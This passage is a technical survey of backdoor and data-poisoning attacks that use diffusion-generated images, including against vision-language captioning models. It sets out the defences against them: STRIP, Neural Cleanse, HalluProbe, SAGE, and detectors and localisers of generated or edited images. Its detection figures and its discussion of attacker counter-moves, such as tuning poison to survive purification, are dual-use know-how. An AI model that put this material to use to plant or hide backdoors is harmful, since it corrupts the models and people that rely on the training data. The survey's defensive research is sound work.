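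The tests don't support that explanation. STRIP has to detect the triggered test images, which contain added noise rather than the diffusion model's changes. If Guo and colleagues ran STRIP on the redrawn training images instead, there was no reason to expect low entropy, because those images don't contain the trigger.

Other tests by Guo and colleagues also leave doubts. They used fine-pruning, which they describe as removing neurons with large weights. Xiang and colleagues describe it as removing neurons that are inactive on clean data, where a backdoor can sit without affecting ordinary answers. Removing large weights would damage normal performance early and might miss the backdoor, which is what happened. Neural Cleanse was built to judge a model class by class, but Guo and colleagues report indices for individual samples and don't explain how they adapted it to a model that writes captions.

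The CBV paper reports no test of filtering, compressing or purifying CBV's training images. This is the biggest gap for a defender, because the diffusion model made those images.

### Why STRIP and Neural Cleanse miss other triggers too

Later work by some of the same researchers shows that these tools can fail against attacks that don't use diffusion. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) used STRIP and Neural Cleanse to tell backdoored vision-language models from clean ones. The attacks all changed the captions. Both tools were right about 90% of the time when the trigger was a simple patch, but only 48% to 56% of the time when it was a shift in colour, where guessing would give 50%. An attack may therefore evade these tools just because its trigger isn't a patch.

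HalluProbe itself looks for the attacker's chosen word. If a model has seen many pictures of people with captions about dogs, it may become too ready to write "dog" whenever the picture gives it little to go on. The defender blurs the evidence by adding heavy noise to a clean picture $V$, giving $V'$, and scores each possible next word $y$ by

$$\ell(y)=(1+\lambda)\,\ell(y\mid V')-\lambda\,\ell(y\mid V),$$

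where $\ell(y\mid V)$ is the model's usual score for the word and $\lambda$ is a strength that the defender sets. This favours words that the model would write without seeing the picture properly. A backdoored model described a skier as a skiing dog under this treatment. HalluProbe repeats the process on 100 pictures, drops the words that also appear in a more careful description, and flags the model if one leftover word is much more common than the next.

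The detection method classified 87.5% to 97.9% of models correctly across six attacks and three model designs. It needs full access to the model but not the trigger or the training data, so it suits someone who has downloaded a finished model.

HalluProbe may not work on CBV, which the HalluProbe paper discusses but doesn't test. CBV leaves every caption unchanged, so the word "dog" appears no more often than it would have anyway. Guo and colleagues suggest in the paper that a stronger version of the treatment might still expose clean-label backdoors, but they think checking incoming pictures may work better against these attacks.

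### The trade-off between strength and detectability

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a trade-off between an attack's strength and its detectability. For example, Han and colleagues ran gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at three noise limits and counted how many of the 500 poisoned images the defences SAGE and Deep k-NN each found. Deep k-NN flags an image when its label disagrees with the labels of most of its neighbours in feature space.

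| Noise limit | Success with no defence | Found by Deep k-NN | Found by SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 75% | 19 | 482 |
| 16/255 | 95% | 39 | 480 |
| 22/255 | 100% | 56 | 496 |

More noise made the attack more reliable but roughly tripled the number of poisoned images that Deep k-NN caught. SAGE found nearly all the poisoned images at every noise limit, so lowering the limit to 8/255 would have reduced the attacker's successes by a quarter without protecting the images from SAGE. The trade-off between reliability and detection depends on the detector, and an attacker seldom knows which one a defender will use.

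HalluProbe's detection rate rose quickly as the attacker poisoned more of the data and levelled off before the attack reached full strength, so an attacker who used little enough poison to escape detection would have had a weak backdoor. Poisoning more images doesn't solve the attacker's problem either. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAGE cut the attack's success by two-thirds after finding only half of the poison, so an attacker who expects to lose half the images has to start with more.

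Diffusion attacks still face a trade-off between strength and distortion, but the distortion takes a different form. Meerza and colleagues say that a larger semantic shift would strengthen DiffUE's protection but might also distort what the picture shows. The distortion then appears as a changed face or an odd colour, which a noise filter misses but a person might notice. Stronger guidance in CBV has a similar drawback.

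### Building a defence around the attack

Most of the defences in these papers were designed for other attacks. A defender who knows how a diffusion attack works could do better, although the papers that introduced the attacks include none of the following tests.

Guided Diffusion Poisoning is the simplest case to test. The defender could run its poisoned images through JPEG compression or PureVQ-GAN and retrain the model on them. If the attack's success rate fell sharply, the attack would still depend on its added noise, and filters that need little compute would be enough to stop it. If the attack still worked, much of its effect would come from the generated base images.

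For CBV, the defender could use the attacker's own tool. The attack raises the CLIP similarity between a dog photograph and a text about people. With $\phi$ and $\psi$ as CLIP's image and text features, the defender could compute

$$r(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(\text{“a person”})\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(\text{caption})\big)$$

for every picture with "dog" in its caption and inspect those with the highest scores. Photographs that really do contain people would also score highly, so someone would have to look at the results. The defender would also have to repeat the test with other words, because the attacker could have chosen cars or pianos instead of people. An attacker who used a different surrogate might leave a weaker mark on CLIP's scores.

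InvLBA applies one learned change to the latent codes of a fifth of the images in the target class. A defender could encode all the images with Stable Diffusion's encoder and compute spectral signatures on the latent codes instead of on a classifier's features. The altered group is large enough to influence the main direction of variation. The later denoising steps may blur the change, and only an experiment could show by how much.

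DiffUE calls for adversarial training in the space where the protection lives. With $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ as the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and $x_T$ as its code for fine detail, a model with parameters $\theta$ would train on

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}L\big(F(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)+u,\,x_T);\theta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $u$ is the worst shift of the semantic code that the training program can find within the limit $\rho$. The ordinary version failed against DiffUE because it taught the model to ignore small pixel changes, and DiffUE's changes aren't confined to small pixel changes. This version would be slow, since every training step would have to run a diffusion decoder, and it might also teach the model to ignore real differences such as a smile.

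The attacker can respond to all of these defenses. Someone who expects purification can include a purifier while computing the poison and keep only the changes that survive it. Han and colleagues consider attackers who make their poisoned images less alike so that SAGE can't use one to find another. They expect this to make each image less effective, but they haven't measured it. They also point out that the attacker has to publish the images before the defender picks which ones to verify, so the attacker can't tune the poison against a reference set that doesn't exist yet.

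## Looking for signs that an image was generated or edited

A poisoned image with no visible noise may still be recognisable as diffusion-generated. The right test depends on how much of the image the model generated. Guided Diffusion Poisoning, InvLBA and DiffUE output whole images, whereas CBV pastes a regenerated region into an otherwise unchanged photograph.

No published study appears to have run detectors for generated or edited images on poisoned training data. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues tried one on their own attack, so the evidence comes from ordinary generated and edited images.

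### Traces of the generator

Stable Diffusion's decoder leaves a trace of its own. The encoder shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, which leaves little room for the random grain that a camera sensor adds to every photograph. Write the photograph as $x=s+n$, where $s$ is the scene and $n$ the grain, and call its latent code $z$. A decoder trained to minimise squared error returns roughly the average of all the photographs that fit the code, $\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]$. The variation in the original photographs splits into two parts:

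$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)\big].$$

The decoder discards grain that the latent code doesn't record, so decoded images have too little power at high frequencies, whereas images with added noise have too much. A generator that works directly on pixels has no such decoder, so its images may not show this trace.

This derivation comes from Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They also passed real photographs through an autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) without generating any new content. The detector Corvi2023 classified 91% of the results as fake, compared with 1% of the untouched photographs. A detector could therefore flag a harmless photograph that someone has run through an AI editing tool.

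The same loss of grain makes generated pictures unusually easy to reconstruct. A defender can pass a suspect picture through the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$ and measure how much it changes:

$$r(x)=d\big(x,\;\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance such as LPIPS. A picture that came out of a similar decoder should change less than a photograph. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes two detectors built on this idea, AEROBLADE, which uses the autoencoder alone, and DIRE, which uses the diffusion process.

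Reconstruction error also rises with the amount of fine detail in a picture. Nebioglu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the two, so a real photograph of a clear sky could look generated. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested an AEROBLADE-style score on 800 real and 700 generated images. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random generated image looks more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.740 or 0.825, depending on which network computed LPIPS. Guessing gives 0.5. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the 0.740 to 0.762 and lowered the 0.825 to 0.776. Some of the seven generators in the test don't use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which probably lowered both AUROCs.

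A single score for the whole picture is a poor way to find a small edit. If a redrawn region covers a share $m$ of the picture, the average error is roughly

$$r=(1-m)\,r_{\text{real}}+m\,r_{\text{generated}}.$$

When $m$ is a quarter, the average moves only a quarter of the way from the value for a real photograph to the value for a generated one.

A redrawn region can also fail to match its surroundings. *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues that generated regions have less fine random variation than the photograph around them, which can produce a seam. Colours may also differ. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, left out pasted edits made with SDXL because the model discoloured the whole picture, making the pasted region extremely visible. Guo and colleagues also tried SDXL for CBV and describe the results as natural, but given the problem reported in *TGIF2*, a sudden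 change in colour at the edge of the subject is still worth checking for.

### Detecting fully generated images

The best detectors of fully generated images are now right more than 90% of the time on standard tests, but compression and resizing weaken many of them. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared its own detector, CuRe, with four others on 20 sets of generated images. It did not retrain any of the detectors to handle compression or resizing. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated images.

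| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 | Reduced to half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.70% | 73.22% | 64.78% | 71.20% |
| DRCT | 73.40% | 71.09% | 64.71% | 63.08% |
| DDA | 85.00% | 77.23% | 70.53% | 75.42% |
| GAPL | 91.30% | 85.78% | 74.68% | 92.65% |
| CuRe | 92.80% | 92.74% | 90.43% | 92.22% |

Other tests rank the detectors differently. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector called PRL averaged 92.1% over fourteen kinds of compression, resizing and blur, compared with 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for DDA. PRL scored lower than both on images that were half size or had a JPEG quality below 80. Each paper's own detector scored highest overall, so a defender should test several on images like those in the suspect dataset.

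*FAIR* (2026) points out that JPEG compression affects detectors by removing the fine texture that many of them rely on, and that heavy compression also adds the edges of 8-by-8 pixel blocks. The paper's training method raised the accuracy of a detector called PatchCraft by 18.55 points at JPEG quality 95, but made the detector worse at quality 50.

Detectors also make more errors on images from generators they weren't trained on. *DailyBench* (2026) trained detectors on images from one generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on images from others. At JPEG quality 50, the FPD detector was right 73.82% of the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 81.73% for FLUX.2 and 84.71% for Z-Image. A defender who doesn't know which generator an attacker used should expect figures closer to these than to the best ones in the table.

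Guided Diffusion Poisoning adds noise to its generated images, which might help hide their lack of camera grain. Nebioglu and colleagues tried something similar on edited pictures by removing the decoder's traces and adding realistic sensor noise. The Corvi2023 detector's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 83.3%, so these changes hid only part of the evidence.

### A generated region in a real photograph

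CBV restores the original pixels outside its mask, where most whole-image detectors find their evidence. Nebioglu and colleagues measured the effect of this restoration using 30,000 photographs. They used a diffusion model to redraw part of each one, which also passed the rest of the picture through the decoder. They then made a second version with the same redrawn content but the original background restored.

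| Detector | Accuracy, whole picture decoded | Accuracy, original background restored | Edited pictures caught, original background restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In a further test, Nebioglu and colleagues restored the real content inside the mask and kept the decoded background. Corvi2023 still classified 88% of these images as fake, compared with 89% when the mask held generated content, so it was hardly using the generated content.

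B-Free held up better, but its success depended on the size of the redrawn region. It caught about 56% of edits that covered up to a fifth of the picture and about 96% of larger ones. CBV's reported quality scores suggest that its masks usually cover more than a quarter of the picture, so B-Free may work well against CBV, though probably less well on photographs with small subjects.

A defender can also exclude the background from the test. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave detectors only the redrawn region, Corvi2023 was right 75.3% of the time. CLIP 10+ was right 87.4% of the time, up from 56.3% on the whole picture. CBV uses Grad-CAM to choose which region to redraw, so a defender could compute a similar heatmap, crop each picture to the highlighted area and run the detector on the crop.

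Training detectors on pictures with restored backgrounds had limited benefit. The best of four models reached 75.3%. A version of B-Free trained this way scored 84.7% overall but only 61.2% on edits made by FLUX.1, an unfamiliar model.

People also found these edits harder to spot. In a study, 153 viewers identified 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of those with restored backgrounds. They wrongly judged 28.4% of real photographs to be edited, so they were about twice as likely to suspect an edit with a restored background as a real photograph. Nebioglu and colleagues nonetheless describe the 56.2% figure as close to guessing. CBV's changes may be harder to see, because a dog it redraws is still a dog in the same place.

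### Finding the redrawn region

Edit-localisation software marks the pixels that someone has changed. Many of these programs look for differences in compression or sensor noise within a picture, so CBV's untouched background should help them. Mareen and colleagues tested several on photographs from MSCOCO, which Guo and colleagues also used. They scored each result by

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

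where $TP$ is the number of redrawn pixels that the software marked correctly, $FP$ the number of other pixels it marked by mistake and $FN$ the number of redrawn pixels it missed. A perfect result is 1.

| Software | Redrawn region pasted into the original | Whole picture regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Localisation software does well on the kind of edit that most whole-image detectors miss, and a defender who doesn't know which attack was used needs both kinds of tool. Softening the edge of the pasted region may not hide it. Photoshop softens edges automatically, but the localisation tool CAT-Net still scored 0.86 on Photoshop edits.

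Mareen and colleagues averaged these scores over edited pictures only, so they don't show how often the software marks something in an untouched photograph, which matters for a large dataset. They also found that training on fully regenerated pictures raised MMFusion's score on such pictures to 0.74, but a version trained only on FLUX.1 scored 0.10 on object edits made with Stable Diffusion 2.

Sharing a picture online can destroy the evidence that it was edited. *SDiFL* (2025) reports that the score of the detector CAT-Net fell from 0.703 to 0.139 on one dataset after the pictures had passed through WeChat, but rose from 0.792 to 0.847 on another. *CBDiff* (2025) reports that another detector, TruFor, still scored 0.569 on the dataset where CAT-Net's score fell. In *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios* (2025), the heaviest blur hurt TruFor more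 than CAT-Net, cutting TruFor's score from 0.531 to 0.147 and CAT-Net's from 0.533 to 0.392. Mareen and colleagues found that enlarging pictures with a generative model significantly weakened the forensic traces.

An attacker who publishes a dataset directly, as Guo and colleagues assume, doesn't have to send it through a social network, so the defender may have files with their traces intact. The defender should then run the software on those files before resizing them for training.

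### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden signal that some image generators add to the pixels. A provenance record is signed information attached to an image file about where the image came from and how it was edited. Both can help a defender identify ordinary synthetic images from services that use them.

Neither watermarks nor provenance records are likely to expose an attacker who runs an open model. Guo and colleagues made CBV's images with versions of Stable Diffusion that anyone can download. An attacker who controls the program can leave out any separate watermarking step and attach no record. Many genuine photographs have no record either, so a missing record proves little. A watermark doesn't show that an image is safe, because someone could add poison to the image after it was watermarked.

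Provenance systems are more useful when they lead to the original picture. One way to find the original is with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture's content that should change little when someone compresses or crops it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes a test with 6,000 edited images made from 500 registered originals. The test checks whether each edited image's fingerprint still leads to the original, then aligns the two pictures and compares them to locate the edit.

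The same procedure could expose CBV poison made from public photographs such as those in MSCOCO. If nobody has recompressed the file, subtracting the original would leave only the changed dog on a blank background. The edits in the benchmark cover at most 25% of the picture. CBV's are probably larger, so a fingerprint search might find the original less often.

### Why "generated" doesn't mean "poisoned"

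Suppose a defender scrapes a million images, of which 200,000 are harmless synthetic pictures and 500 are diffusion poison. A detector flags 90% of synthetic images, including the poison, and 1% of real photographs.

| Type of image | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 799,500 | 7,995 |
| Harmless synthetic images | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Diffusion poison | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 188,445 |

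About one in 419 flagged images is poison. A perfect detector would hardly improve this ratio, because it would flag all 200,500 synthetic images, of which one in 401 is poison. Discarding everything the imperfect detector flags would remove 90% of the poison, but also 19% of the collection. That might suit someone who wants only photographs, but it wouldn't identify an attack.

The result is worse if the poison consists of redrawn regions in real photographs. If the detector caught only 11.4% of these, as Corvi2023 did in the test with restored backgrounds, it would flag 57 of the 500. About one flagged image in 3,300 would be poison, compared with one in 2,000 in the whole collection, so a defender who inspected only flagged images would expect to find less poison than one who inspected the same number at random.

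Detection is more informative when a dataset is supposed to contain only untouched photographs. If 150 of 3,000 pictures were poisoned, software that flagged 90% of the altered pictures and 1% of the others would flag 135 poisoned images and about 29 clean ones. Real datasets may also contain harmless edits made with tools such as Photoshop's Generative Fill, which leave the same kind of pasted region, so someone would still have to find out why each picture was edited.

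Datasets that deliberately include synthetic images are harder to check. Xiang and colleagues expect the usual flaws in generated images to hide triggers, but they don't directly compare how hard the same poison is to detect among real photographs and among generated images. A generated-image detector would be of little use for these datasets. In their CIFAR-10 sample, the target class had 100 real images and 400 generated ones, of which at most 100 were poisoned. A perfect detector would flag all 400, and discarding them would undo the augmentation.

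The generator can also be the source of the poison. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures with triggers in one class, so that the models reproduced the triggers when asked for ordinary pictures of that class. They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. A coarse striped trigger worked on 99.61% of test images, compared with 96.80% when they poisoned the classifier's real training images directly. The Narcissus trigger, which has finer detail, worked on 63.29%, down from 98.79% with direct poisoning.

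Fine triggers worked even less well with Stable Diffusion, whose latent code loses small details. Ordinary fine-tuning on the COMBAT trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues raised this to 46.5% by making the trigger smoother, using the same trigger for the whole class, and changing the fine-tuning method. Someone checking generated training images should therefore look for both fine speckle and broad patterns that recur within one class.

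A defender with a trusted copy of the same diffusion model could generate clean images from the same prompts or source photographs and compare them with the suspect images class by class. Both sets would have the generator's usual flaws, so a difference confined to one class would be easier to spot than in a comparison with real photographs. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report trying this.
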